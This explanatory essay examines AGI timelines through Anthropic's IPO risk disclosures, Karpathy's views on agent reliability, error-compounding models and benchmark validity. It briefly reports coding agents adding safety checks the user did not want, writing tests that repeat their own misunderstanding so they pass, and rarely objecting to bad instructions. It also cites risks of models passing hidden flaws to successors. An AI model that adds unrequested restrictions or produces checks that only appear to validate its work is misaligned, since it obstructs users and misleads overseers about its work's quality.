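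On that reading, people who buy Anthropic shares for steady software profits are funding a more ambitious project than they may want, and they will have little power to change it. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company owned by the seven co-founders holds a single special share with 50.1 per cent of the votes on ordinary matters. A trust with no financial interest in Anthropic elects a majority of the directors. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so the law requires it to balance shareholders' financial interests with the interests of people its conduct affects and with its stated purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit.

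The Los Angeles Times quotes Anthropic's warning to investors that "we cannot assure you that we will achieve our Company Purpose". Anthropic also warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and says that its models write a growing share of its code and increasingly perform its research, including safety research. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that the company also warns that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI accident.

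Anthropic lists AI self-improvement among its risks as well as in its business plan. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* describes the company's concern that models could pass on to their successors flaws that would be hard to find or remove. Anthropic also tells investors that AI might advance faster than the company can test and safeguard new models, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. The rocket company SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, devoted 38 pages to risks when it went public in June, compared with Anthropic's 93.

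Investors should not treat these warnings as forecasts. Companies list risks partly to protect themselves if shareholders sue. Jay Ritter, an expert on share offerings at the University of Florida, told CBS News that long lists are common. A company can disclose a danger it thinks very unlikely, and a warning that AI might get out of control includes no date or probability. The claims about economic change also appear in a document meant to sell shares. Still, the prospectus is better evidence than an interview, because Anthropic can face legal consequences for misleading investors.

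Anthropic's safety commitments affect when investors would see any return. After the listing, Dario Amodei said Anthropic would take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems were safe and would stay under human control. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* also quotes his promise not to give in to business pressure. thezvi finds the prospectus less firm, reading it to mean that Anthropic is willing to slow the wider race only if the rest of the industry does the same.

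OpenAI's investors have no comparable public document. CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO* reports that the company filed for a listing in June 2026, but the filing was confidential, so the draft prospectus is not public. According to The Standard's *OpenAI, ready to IPO in 2027* (2026), Greg Brockman said in November that he thought OpenAI would be ready to go public in 2027. He also said that businesses now provided most of its revenue.

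## Why people who build with AI can expect fast progress and a longer wait

Engineers who use AI models every day often report rapid progress and still expect a long wait for AGI. They see each new model do things the last one couldn't, but they also see how much of its work someone has to check or redo. The two beliefs are consistent if the remaining problems shrink slowly, or not at all, as benchmark scores rise.

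Andrej Karpathy is the best-known person to have held both beliefs. He was a founding member of OpenAI, led Tesla's work on self-driving cars from 2017 to 2022 and later founded the education company Eureka Labs. In October 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, that the latest models were amazing and that AGI would take about ten more years. Fortune (2025) reported that he considered his timeline five to ten times more pessimistic than the usual public predictions.

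*OpenAI Cofounder Karpathy Says Great AI Agents Are Still a Decade Away* (Weber and Renbarger, 2025) distinguishes Karpathy from critics such as Gary Marcus, who think generative AI has fundamental limits. Karpathy thought the remaining problems were difficult but solvable. He also expected enough demand to use the data centres that companies were building, so he did not disagree with investors who wanted only a good business.

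### A decade of agents

People in the industry had been calling 2025 the year of agents. Karpathy preferred "the decade of agents", but by "agent" he meant something a manager could take on like an employee or an intern. Nobody did this with the models of 2025, he said, because "they just don't work". They weren't intelligent enough, were poor at operating a computer, and couldn't remember what someone had told them.

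Andrej Karpathy spent a little over a month writing nanochat, a simple ChatGPT-style system of about 8,000 lines of code, and coding agents were little help. He had written his own routine to synchronize eight processors during training, and the agents kept trying to replace it with a standard component that he didn't need. They also added safety checks he didn't want and used outdated functions. They were more useful when he had to translate one component into Rust, a programming language he knew less well. For that task, he had a working version to copy and tests to check whether the new one matched it.

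Patel pointed out that the case for early AGI relies on AI automating AI research, which involves a lot of code that nobody has written before. Karpathy agreed, and said this was one reason for his longer timelines. He also saw no sharp line between AI and older tools, such as compilers and search engines, that had already made programmers faster. "We're in an intelligence explosion already and have been for decades," he said, a remark the newsletter Understanding AI quotes with approval. Its author had counted more than 30 instances of Meta using earlier Llama models to filter or generate training data for Llama 3, but expects companies to keep hiring people to oversee this kind of work for many years.

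Karpathy admitted that his ten-year estimate was an intuition. In his 15 years in the field, he had often heard respected people make overly optimistic predictions, and he had made some too. At OpenAI he had worked on an agent that used web pages through a keyboard and mouse. It learned almost nothing because random clicking rarely earned a reward. Such agents became practical years later, when researchers could build them on top of language models. This history gives good reason to suspect that today's agents also lack some essential part. It doesn't show how many parts are missing, so it supports an estimate of five or 20 years about as well as ten.

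### The march of nines

Karpathy's time at Tesla gave him a more specific reason for caution. Carnegie Mellon University had a truck driving itself on roads in 1986. Around 2014, a friend at the company that became Waymo took Karpathy for a drive around Palo Alto in a self-driving car. The car made no mistakes, and Karpathy thought the technology was nearly ready. In 2025 he still considered the job unfinished because there were few cars, they were expensive, and remote staff helped run them.

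He explained the delay by counting reliability in nines. Working 90 per cent of the time is one nine, 99 per cent is two and 99.9 per cent is three. In his experience, each nine takes about as much work as the one before, and Tesla added two or three during his five years there. The first nine is enough for an impressive demonstration, but a casual observer would barely notice the later ones, since going from 99 to 99.9 per cent changes the result of fewer than one trip in a hundred.

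Extra nines of reliability matter most where mistakes do the most damage. Karpathy thought this applied to serious software as well as cars, because one error could expose millions of people's personal data. Patel objected that language models already have much of the common sense that self-driving teams had to build from nothing, and that copying software costs far less than building cars. Karpathy conceded that AI would spread much faster in purely digital work, but thought the models still had many gaps in their understanding.

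The comparison with cars is weaker for drafts, prototypes and other work that a person will check before mistakes matter. One nine, or 90% reliability, may be enough for those. A product builder can therefore run a fast-growing business on a model that she would never let act on her customers' accounts unsupervised.

### How small errors add up

Longer tasks require each step to be more reliable. Suppose a task has n steps, the agent gets each one right with probability p, any mistake ruins the task, and mistakes are independent. The agent then completes the task with probability pⁿ.

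| Success at each step | 20-step task | 200-step task |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 36% | Less than 0.01% |
| 99% | 82% | 13% |
| 99.9% | 98% | 82% |

This is a reason to expect both fast progress and a long wait. A small increase in p, from 95 to 99 per cent, turns an agent that fails at most 20-step tasks into one that completes most of them, but it still fails at the great majority of 200-step tasks.

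Real mistakes aren't independent. If the 5 per cent of failed steps all came from one task in 20 that the agent could not do at all, it would complete 95 per cent of 20-step tasks, not the 36 per cent expected if mistakes were independent. Agents can also notice mistakes and repair them. An agent that gets 95 per cent of steps right the first time and repairs nine tenths of its errors ends up with 99.5 per cent of them right, which gives it a 90 per cent chance of completing a 20-step task.

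An agent can fix a mistake most easily when something outside it reveals the mistake, such as a crash or a failed test. But if the agent has misunderstood what the customer wanted, it may write tests that contain the same misunderstanding, and all of them will pass.

### Half-lives and 80 per cent horizons

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, applied this reasoning to METR's time horizons in *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025). He supposed that an agent runs the same risk of a fatal mistake in every minute of a task, with the minutes measured by how long a person would take. Its chance of success then falls in the way that a radioactive substance decays. If H is the 50 per cent horizon, the chance of completing a task of length t is:

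p(t) = 2^(−t/H)

To find the 80 per cent horizon, set p(t) to 0.8. This gives t = H × log₂(1/0.8), or about 0.32H. Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50 per cent horizon of about 12 hours, so the model predicts these horizons for it:

| Success rate required | Longest task |
|---|---|
| 50% | 12 hours |
| 80% | 3 hours 50 minutes |
| 90% | 1 hour 50 minutes |
| 99% | 10 minutes |
| 99.9% | 1 minute |

Ord's model also gives a version of Karpathy's rule. Cutting failures on a task of fixed length to a tenth adds one nine of reliability. To do that, H has to become about ten times as long, which takes 3.3 doublings. If H doubles at a steady rate, each nine therefore takes the same time, about 13 months if H doubles every four months and 23 months if it doubles every seven. By Karpathy's account, Tesla needed 20 to 30 months for each nine.

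For 99 per cent reliability on tasks that take a person a full working day, H would have to be about 550 hours. H was 12 hours in February 2026, so it would reach 550 around the end of 2027 at the four-month rate and in spring 2029 at the seven-month rate. Reaching 99.9 per cent would take until early 2029 or spring 2031. These dates are years away, but well before the end of Karpathy's decade. Someone who accepts both the trend and Ord's model needs another reason to expect AGI as late as 2035.

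METR's measurements suggest that Ord's formula overestimates reliability. When METR first tested Claude Opus 4.5, on its original set of tasks, it estimated a 50 per cent horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80 per cent horizon of 27 minutes, a ratio of 0.09. The formula would have predicted an 80 per cent horizon of 93 minutes. OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, released the same month, had horizons of 2 hours 42 minutes and 32 minutes, a ratio of 0.20. Opus 4.5 therefore had a much longer horizon than GPT-5.1-Codex-Max at 50 per cent reliability, but not at 80 per cent.

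An agent may have a low ratio because it is excellent at some kinds of task and bad at others, not because it is careless. If half the tasks were tidy, with a half-life of 20 hours, and half were messy, with a half-life of one hour, Ord's model would be exactly right for each kind. But across all the tasks, the 50 per cent horizon would be about 3 hours 15 minutes and the 80 per cent horizon about 41 minutes, a ratio of 0.21. METR's finding that GPT-5 always succeeded at some tasks and always failed at others of similar length fits this explanation. A user who had learned which tasks were tidy could get much better results from such an agent than its 80 per cent horizon suggests, while a new user could get much worse results.

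There is also some reason to doubt METR's curve at high success rates. Extending the curve for Opus 4.5 to a 99 per cent success rate gives a horizon of about seven seconds, which is implausibly short for a model that professional programmers were using all day. A few faulty short tasks could greatly distort that end of the curve.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton (2026) measured reliability separately from accuracy in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. They checked whether agents gave consistent results on repeated runs, coped with small changes to a task, failed predictably and avoided serious damage when they failed. Across 14 models and two benchmarks, they found that recent gains in capability had brought only small improvements in reliability. The paper appeared in February 2026, so it doesn't cover the stronger models that followed.

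### Learning on the job

Even a perfectly reliable agent would make a strange employee if it forgot everything overnight. Karpathy's explanation of this problem starts with the two places where a language model holds information. Its weights are numbers set during training and fixed afterwards, and its context window is the text it can refer to while it works. He compared the weights to a hazy memory of something read a year ago, and the context window to working memory.

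Patel calculated the difference for Meta's Llama 3. The version with 70 billion parameters was trained on 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), so its weights hold about 0.07 bits for each training token. For each token in its context window, it stores about 320 kilobytes, roughly 35 million times as much.

People move information from short-term to long-term memory, and Karpathy thinks this happens during sleep. Language models have no such stage. Each session starts from the same weights, so a model that a company has used for six months has no more information about the company than it had on the first day, unless someone puts that information into its context window.

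One option is to keep everything in the context window, but that takes a lot of memory. At Llama 3's rate, a million tokens would take up 320 gigabytes. Someone who read for eight hours a day would get through roughly 40 million tokens in a year, and storing them would take almost 13 terabytes. Newer models store context more efficiently, and an agent can write notes for itself and read only the ones it needs. But notes help only if the agent can predict what will matter later, and much of what an experienced employee knows never gets written down.

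Patel also suggested that continual learning might appear without anyone designing it. Models learned to pick up patterns from their context window as a by-product of learning to predict text. If developers rewarded a model for its results over many linked sessions, it might learn to keep useful memories. Karpathy was doubtful, because a model that always restarts from the same weights has nowhere to keep what it learned. He thought developers would probably need to add a stage that turns each day's experience into changes to the weights, perhaps with a small set of extra weights for each user.

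Karpathy also called reinforcement learning, in which models learn from practice, "terrible", though better than what came before it. A model might attempt a mathematics problem 100 times and get the right answer three times. Training then makes every step of those three attempts more likely, including the wrong turns the model took before it recovered. A person would go back over the solution and work out which parts had helped. Reinforcement learning also needs an automatic way to tell good answers from bad ones, which programmers can usually supply for code but a manager can't supply for tactful emails.

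People who expect AGI soon can accept all of this and still argue that AGI doesn't have to wait for models that learn like employees. In *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, Patel says Amodei expects "a country of geniuses in a data center" within a few years. If models become good enough at research without continual learning, they might work out how to add it. This is plausible, but the date of AGI would then depend on how soon models can do original research, the kind of work for which Karpathy found them least useful.

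### Karpathy's change of mind

Karpathy's opinion of coding agents changed within weeks. On 26 December 2025 he wrote that he had never felt so far behind as a programmer and might be ten times as powerful if he learned to use the new tools properly (Alberto, 2026, *Andrej Karpathy Joins Anthropic*). He later wrote, in a post that Willison quotes, that coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since". By March 2026 he was telling the *No Priors* podcast that he had hardly typed a line of code since December, according to Fortune (2026).

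In The Decoder's *Andrej Karpathy says programming is "unrecognizable" now that AI agents actually work*, Karpathy gives the example of a dashboard for analysing video. He described what he wanted in plain English, and an AI agent built it in 30 minutes, solving problems along the way. He says it would have taken him a weekend three months earlier.

He also went back to nanochat, where coding agents had been so little use. His new system, autoresearch, has an agent run hundreds of experiments to find better ways to train nanochat. Tobias Lütke, Shopify's chief executive, tried a similar method on Liquid, software the company uses to build web pages. Hundreds of people had been improving Liquid for 20 years, but about 120 automated experiments produced 93 changes that together made it 53 per cent faster on a benchmark. Willison, an experienced programmer, thinks the 974 existing tests were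 essential because they showed at once when an experiment had broken something.

These results weaken one of Karpathy's reasons for expecting a long wait. In October he said that agents were bad at code nobody had written before, and by March they were finding improvements that experienced programmers had missed. But autoresearch and Lütke's project both gave the agent a number to improve and a quick way to measure it, so these projects are much weaker evidence that an agent can decide which problem is worth working on.

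Karpathy gives the same explanation for the uneven progress. In April he wrote that coding had advanced so quickly because software can check the results automatically and because business customers pay well for it. In *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook*, Dubach quotes him telling founders that models "fly" on work that reinforcement learning covered and struggle elsewhere. Dubach takes him to mean that everything will be automatable eventually, with the order depending mostly on how easy the results are to check. According to a listener's notes on the March podcast, *No Priors*, Karpathy said that a model can seem like a brilliant PhD student and a 10-year-old at the same time. When asked for a joke, the best models still told the same one as four years earlier, about atoms making everything up.

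The agents' mistakes have changed too. The Decoder reports that by January he saw few simple syntax errors and more of the subtle misunderstandings that a hasty junior programmer might have. Agents made wrong assumptions and built on them without checking. They rarely asked questions or objected to a bad instruction, and they might write 1,000 lines where 100 would do. Errors like these are harder for an agent to repair than a crash, because it gets no sign that anything has gone wrong.

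In May, Karpathy joined Anthropic to build a team that uses Claude to speed up research on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model (Buntz, 2026, *Why Anthropic hired OpenAI co-founder and Software 3.0 proponent Karpathy*). Seven months earlier, he had told Patel that he didn't think he could uniquely improve what the laboratories were doing. He now works on the kind of automated research that he had treated as a distant prospect in October.

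Business Today's *Only 5,000 people have access to AI agents that can tackle years of work in weeks* describes his most recent comments, an October 2026 post that divides people by their experience of AI. About six billion have barely used a language model, up to two billion use free tools, and around 20 million use the best public models professionally in fields such as programming and mathematics. A few thousand have access to the most advanced systems. He writes that most professionals "still see only a modest uplift", while a small number feel the curve "going vertical".

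Karpathy gives no new date for AGI in these later statements. His forecast of about a decade, which would mean around 2035, predates the change, so it can't safely be quoted as his current view, but there is little basis for saying that he has dropped it. Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, says that Karpathy "completely reversed his view", which is true of coding agents but not clearly of AGI. Willison noticed in October that Karpathy was using "agent" to mean a replacement for an employee, and argued that coding agents, which use software tools in a loop, already worked. A model can be a superb coding agent and still lack the continual learning that Karpathy wanted in an employee.

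His silence is also harder to interpret than it would have been a year ago. Alberto points out that people at frontier laboratories can't say whatever they want, and Karpathy now works for a company whose business depends on what the public believes about AI.

### Short-term optimism and a 2040 median

Ege Erdil still expects both fast progress and a longer wait for general intelligence after the progress of 2026. He co-founded Mechanize, a company that builds training environments for AI agents. In November he discussed the future of AI with Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI takes over AI research and soon far surpasses people. According to *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Erdil expects that by next year AI will be able to beat any video game on the Steam store and control robots that fold laundry at about human speed,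 but his median date for full automation is 2040.

Erdil also gives a 20 per cent chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50 per cent and expects superintelligence in 2027. They agreed that this wasn't a huge difference, since even a 20 per cent chance warrants a serious plan.

FutureSearch, which contributed forecasts to *AI 2027*, likewise expects a takeoff driven by automated research to take much longer than the scenario describes. Wiblin considers the gap between clean tasks and messy ones one of the biggest open questions in forecasting AGI. In July he found the evidence of acceleration impressive but less decisive than it looked.

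### Whether language models are a dead end

Karpathy and Erdil expect a long wait because much work remains. Some prominent researchers also expect one, because they think the field is working on the wrong kind of system. Most researchers on the AAAI panel partly agreed, doubting that scaling up current methods would produce AGI.

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks and formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, has argued that language models accumulate errors because they produce one token at a time. If each token has a probability e of introducing an error the answer can't recover from, an answer of n tokens is sound with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. If e is 0.1 per cent, a 1,000-token answer would be sound 37 per cent of the time and a 10,000-token answer almost never.

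This argument relies on the compounding formula again, and the same reply applies. Models that reason at length often write tens of thousands of tokens before they answer, and they still solve hard problems because a wrong token rarely ruins the answer. Patel told Karpathy that models seemed most intelligent to him when they noticed a mistake and went back to correct it. Mathematics is a demanding test because one bad step can invalidate a proof. In his October post, Karpathy mentions 722 AI-produced manuscripts on frontier mathematics, though he expects mathematicians to spend a good while working through them.

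Another of LeCun's arguments, which long proofs don't rebut, is that text conveys little about the physical world, and that a small child learns more about how objects behave by looking and touching than any model could by reading. He therefore wants systems that learn from video and other sensory data to predict the effects of their actions, and that use these predictions to plan. The argument is strong for robots and for definitions of AGI that include physical work. It matters less for research, programming and other office jobs, where models have advanced quickly without much experience of the physical world. Developers can also train language models on images and video, so a shortage of sensory data may be a limit of today's models rather than of the method.

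Fortune reports that Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, has also called language models a "dead end". He wants machines that learn from their own experience, as animals do, instead of imitating what people have written. Karpathy replied that animals don't start from nothing. A newborn zebra can run within minutes, so evolution must have built in most of that ability. He called pretraining a "crappy evolution", a practical substitute that gives a model some knowledge and ability before it starts learning from experience.

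Patel was not fully convinced, because human DNA holds only about three gigabytes, far too little to specify every connection in a brain. Evolution therefore seems to pass on a way of learning more than knowledge. Karpathy accepted part of this. He said pretraining gives a model both knowledge and a way of learning, and that the knowledge may hold it back because models rely on what they have memorized in unfamiliar situations. He would like to remove much of that knowledge and keep a "cognitive core" that can solve problems.

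Karpathy and Sutton agree that today's models don't learn from experience the way people do, but Karpathy expects engineers to add this ability to language models, while Sutton would start with a different kind of system. If Karpathy is right, the models on sale now are early versions of AGI, and money spent improving them also brings AGI closer. If Sutton is right, these models could keep getting more useful for years without bringing AGI much nearer.

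## Whether benchmark gains show broad competence

Benchmark scores are the main public evidence that AI is improving quickly. People on both sides accept most of the scores but disagree about what they measure. Those who expect AGI soon take rising scores on many hard tests as a sign of growing general ability, while those who expect a longer wait suspect that models are mostly getting better at tasks that make good test questions.

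### How fast hard benchmarks have fallen

FrontierMath is Epoch AI's collection of original mathematics problems, and Tier 4 contains the hardest of them. When Epoch AI launched the tier in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 per cent of its problems. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 98 per cent.

Humanity's Last Exam was meant to test the limits of human knowledge in most academic fields. Hastings-Woodhouse writes in *Why there's so much disagreement about the timeline for advanced AI* that more than 1,000 specialists contributed its 2,500 questions. OpenAI's o1 model scored 8 per cent, and o3 scored 20 per cent a few months later.

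The game-like puzzles of ARC-AGI-3 were even harder for AI at first. They come without instructions, so the player has to work out what the controls do and how to win. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives scores of 0.43 per cent for GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, and 0.18 per cent for Claude Opus 4.7. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8 per cent in July, and Astra reached 62.7 per cent in September, less than five months after GPT-5.5 came out.

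ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, had expected that even a model that could win a game would need many more moves than a person to learn how. But according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra used fewer moves than the median person on 96 per cent of levels when it ran with OpenAI's memory features. The comparison group came from about 500 members of the public, whom ARC Prize had not chosen for their skill at puzzles.

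### Leaked questions and faulty marking

A model may have seen a test's questions during training. Sarma and colleagues report that researchers have documented such leaks in many widely used benchmarks. Suppose a model can really solve a share a of the questions, has memorized a share c, and gets every memorized question right. If the memorized questions are no easier or harder than the rest, its score will be:

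score = a + c(1 − a)

A model that can solve 40 per cent of a test's questions and has memorized the answers to a fifth of them will score 52 per cent. Memorization on that scale could easily change which of two rival models ranks first, but it could not explain the rise on FrontierMath. A model that could solve only 5 per cent of the Tier 4 problems without memorized answers would have to memorize about 98 per cent of them to score 98 per cent.

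Benchmarks can also mark correct answers wrong. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems taken from real software projects. OpenAI examined the 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4 per cent had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or 16 per cent of the benchmark. OpenAI also found that frontier models had seen some of the problems in training, and concluded that the benchmark was no longer a good measure of coding ability.

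Faulty tests lower a model's score by rejecting correct solutions, while leaks raise it if the model has memorised the expected answers. Together, these errors are especially misleading near the top of the scale, where a model may be able to pass a faulty test only by reproducing a memorised solution. A rise from 80 to 90 per cent on SWE-bench Verified is therefore weak evidence of progress, although a rise from 10 to 70 would be hard to explain without some progress.

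FrontierMath had errors too. Epoch AI found them in 42 per cent of the problems and corrected the collection in June 2026, which reduced Tier 4 from 50 problems to 43. The launch score and Astra's score therefore come from slightly different tests. But even if 42 per cent of the original Tier 4 problems had been impossible to get right, a score of 5 per cent on the whole tier would mean solving about 9 per cent of the valid problems, still far below 98 per cent.

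Test designers can check whether a model has only memorized leaked questions by rewording them or using similar new ones, as *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) recommends. Such a model will do worse on the changed questions. Designers can also keep some questions private, as the developers of Humanity's Last Exam did. Neither method prevents a laboratory from training on many similar problems, and it is debatable whether that counts as cheating, since students prepare for exams in much the same way.

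### What the harness adds

The harness affected Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score much more than leaks or marking errors did. ARC Prize's standard harness treats every company's model the same way. It provides all the information needed to play and lets the model carry forward any notes it writes. OpenAI's own features also preserve the private reasoning behind earlier moves and summarize a session when it no longer fits in the context window. ARC Prize ran Astra with both setups at six levels of reasoning effort.

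| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | With OpenAI's memory features |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The difference ranges from 36 points at maximum effort to 80 at low effort. As TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out, Astra did better with OpenAI's features and no reasoning than with the standard harness and maximum reasoning. Oddly, Astra scored higher on the standard harness with no reasoning than with a little, possibly because a model that cannot reason in private puts more of its thinking into its notes, which the harness keeps.

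OpenAI had found a similar effect with GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and, once the record of a game passed 175,000 characters, dropped the oldest parts. Sol had to work out the game again at each turn and gradually lost the record of how it had begun. With both problems fixed, its score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and it produced about a sixth as much text.

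News reports often compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with Sol's 7.8, but these figures came from different harnesses. On the standard harness, the score rose from 7.8 to 62.7 per cent, which is about 60 per cent of the apparent gain. The change of harness explains much of the apparent gain but not the overall trend, since scores also rose sharply across GPT-5.5, Sol and Astra on the standard harness.

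ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to win these games with the standard harness, which also allows a fair comparison between companies. OpenAI replies that its customers use the memory features, so a test without those features understates what customers are buying. OpenAI's case seems stronger when comparing models with people, who remember what they were thinking one move ago. The standard harness is more useful for measuring how much a model can do without outside help.

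Even a perfect score would leave much untested, because the games follow fixed rules and have a definite end. ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is AGI.

### What a percentage counts

ARC-AGI-3 compares the number of moves a model needs with the number a person needs, so a model can win a game and still lose marks for using more moves. A score of 60 per cent therefore may not mean that the model completed 60 per cent of the tasks. People can solve every game in the benchmark, yet OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would have scored 48 per cent on the public set.

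Other benchmarks give partial credit for unfinished tasks. Suppose each task has ten stages, which an agent has to complete in order, and it stops at its first failure. If it has the same chance of success at each stage, its scores would be:

| Success at each stage | Average share of stages completed | Tasks finished |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 36% | 11% |
| 95% | 76% | 60% |
| 99% | 95% | 90% |

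Partial credit raises the agent's score by up to about 25 points in the middle of the range but makes little difference near the top. It could therefore explain why an agent with a respectable score rarely finishes a task, but not a rise to nearly 100 per cent. Partial credit also helps forecasters, because it shows when the success rate at each stage rises from 50 to 80 per cent, which a count of finished tasks would almost miss.

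### Tasks that are easy to check

People who write benchmarks prefer tasks whose answers a computer can mark. As Hastings-Woodhouse points out, reinforcement learning also works best on these tasks, so AI is likely to improve fastest in the fields with the best tests.

Most jobs are less tidy than benchmark tasks. Hastings-Woodhouse gives the example of an employee who receives conflicting feedback from several people and finds out only later whether a decision was a good one. A model can write an excellent email, but it will struggle to follow up on a conversation with a colleague if nobody has told it what the conversation covered.

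Nobody can say how large this error is, because nobody has measured the missing tasks. Suppose 30 per cent of the work in some occupation is easy to check, and a model does 98 per cent of that part correctly. That benchmark score is compatible with the model doing anywhere from about 29 per cent of the whole job, if it can do none of the rest, to 98 per cent, if it does the rest equally well.

The choice of tasks, unlike leaks, faulty marking or the harness, could explain why scores have risen so quickly while AGI remains far away. Models would have really improved, but only at work that is easy to test. ARC-AGI-3 is some evidence against this, since its designers tried to measure how well a model learns something unfamiliar. But a computer can mark ARC-AGI-3 too, and a laboratory could try to raise its score by training a model on thousands of invented games.

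### Why scores rise together

People who expect AGI soon have a good reply to the objection about untested work. A model that does well on one benchmark usually does well on the others. If models were merely learning one kind of test at a time, their scores on different benchmarks would be largely unrelated.

Psychologists noticed the same pattern in people more than a century ago. Schoolchildren who did well in one subject tended to do well in the rest, and Charles Spearman proposed that a single general factor, now known as g, explained their results. If AI models have something similar, their progress on existing benchmarks may be evidence of how well they would do work we haven't tested.

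Epoch AI calculated correlations between pairs of benchmarks, where 1 means that two benchmarks rise and fall in perfect step and 0 means that they have no linear relationship. It split the pairs by whether both tests belonged to the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and found a median correlation of 0.68 in one group and 0.79 in the other. Using data on more than 4,000 models from a public leaderboard, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) found in *AI Cartography* that benchmarks were more closely related than the usual way of reporting them assumes.

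Scores on different benchmarks are correlated partly because the comparisons include both old and new models. Reading ability and shoe size are strongly correlated among schoolchildren, because older children have bigger feet and read better. Epoch AI warns that models released years apart will similarly differ on almost any task.

A simple model shows how large this effect could be. Suppose a model's score on each of two tests is the sum of a part that depends on its release date and a part that is specific to that test. If the first part has standard deviation T, the second has standard deviation S, and the test-specific parts are unrelated, the correlation between the tests is:

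r = T² / (T² + S²)

If T is 10 points and S is 5, the correlation is 0.8, about as high as those Epoch AI found. But the correlation would be zero among models released on the same day. A high correlation therefore doesn't show that doing well on one test makes a model better at the other. It could also arise because laboratories work on mathematics, coding and science at the same time.

Researchers disagree about how many common factors lie behind benchmark scores. The *ADELE technical blog*, about an AI evaluation project, compares three earlier studies. One found a single general factor, another found two, and a third found separate factors for reasoning, comprehension and language modelling. The blog attributes these differences to the studies using different models and too few kinds of benchmark.

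### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI's index of model capabilities assumes that one number can summarize most of what benchmarks measure. It gives each model a capability C. Each benchmark has a difficulty D, on the same scale, and a slope k that determines how quickly scores rise as models improve. The expected score is:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(C − D)))

On a benchmark with a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.2, a model with a capability of 140 should score 12 per cent, one with 150 should score 50 per cent, and one with 160 should score 88 per cent. At 170 the expected score is 98 per cent, and the benchmark is saturated. Epoch AI chooses the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all the available scores. It can then compare two models that never took the same test, as long as other models connect the tests they did take.

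The scale is arbitrary, so an increase from 130 to 140 does not necessarily represent the same gain in intelligence as an increase from 150 to 160. Equal increases mean only that a model's odds of success on a given benchmark have risen by the same factor.

The best non-reasoning models gained about 6 points a year, according to Epoch AI. The best models overall have gained 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first models trained to reason at length before answering. On the benchmark in the example, rising from 10 to 90 per cent requires a gain of 22 points, which would take nearly four years at the old rate and about a year and a half at the new one. This helps explain why tests now become too easy so quickly.

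GPT-4 scored 126 on the index in March 2023, GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, and Claude Fable 5 scored 162 in June 2026. Epoch AI later gave GPT-6 Astra 167, only slightly above the trend's prediction of about 165, although Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score was eight times Sol's. A benchmark can go from nearly impossible to nearly solved while general progress continues at its usual pace, if the best models are at the level of ability where scores on that benchmark rise fastest.

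### What a common factor predicts

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports that a single index value for each model closely predicted its scores on 39 benchmarks. It also reports a smaller second dimension in the scores, nicknamed "Claudiness" after Anthropic's models. A company could therefore reasonably expect a model with a higher index value to do better on a new task that resembles existing benchmarks. Anyone who predicts that models will stop improving at such tasks needs a specific reason.

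The index is a much weaker guide to abilities that its benchmarks don't cover. Its correlation with a typical benchmark is 0.90, but some of that agreement is automatic because each benchmark helps determine the index. Even among these benchmarks, the lowest correlation is 0.46. The correlation for a task that no benchmark resembles is unknown.

Intelligence tests predict how well people will do at many jobs partly because few people spend years practising for the tests. But AI laboratories train their models on work that resembles benchmarks, which could raise the models' scores without improving anything else. Hardy and colleagues also found that some questions on the leaderboard were related in ways that the abilities being measured did not explain, so treating each question as independent evidence would overstate how much evidence they provide.

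The common factor rose a great deal between GPT-4 and GPT-5, with GPT-5 scoring 24 points higher on the index. But Hendrycks and colleagues gave both models zero for storing new long-term memories, an ability every employee needs.

### Measuring breadth directly

The ten-domain test by Hendrycks and colleagues scores each ability separately, with 10 points for each, so it does not rely on a common factor. Its standard is the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. The researchers took the abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed by analysing more than a century of results from human intelligence tests. They left out physical skills such as movement and touch.

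| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
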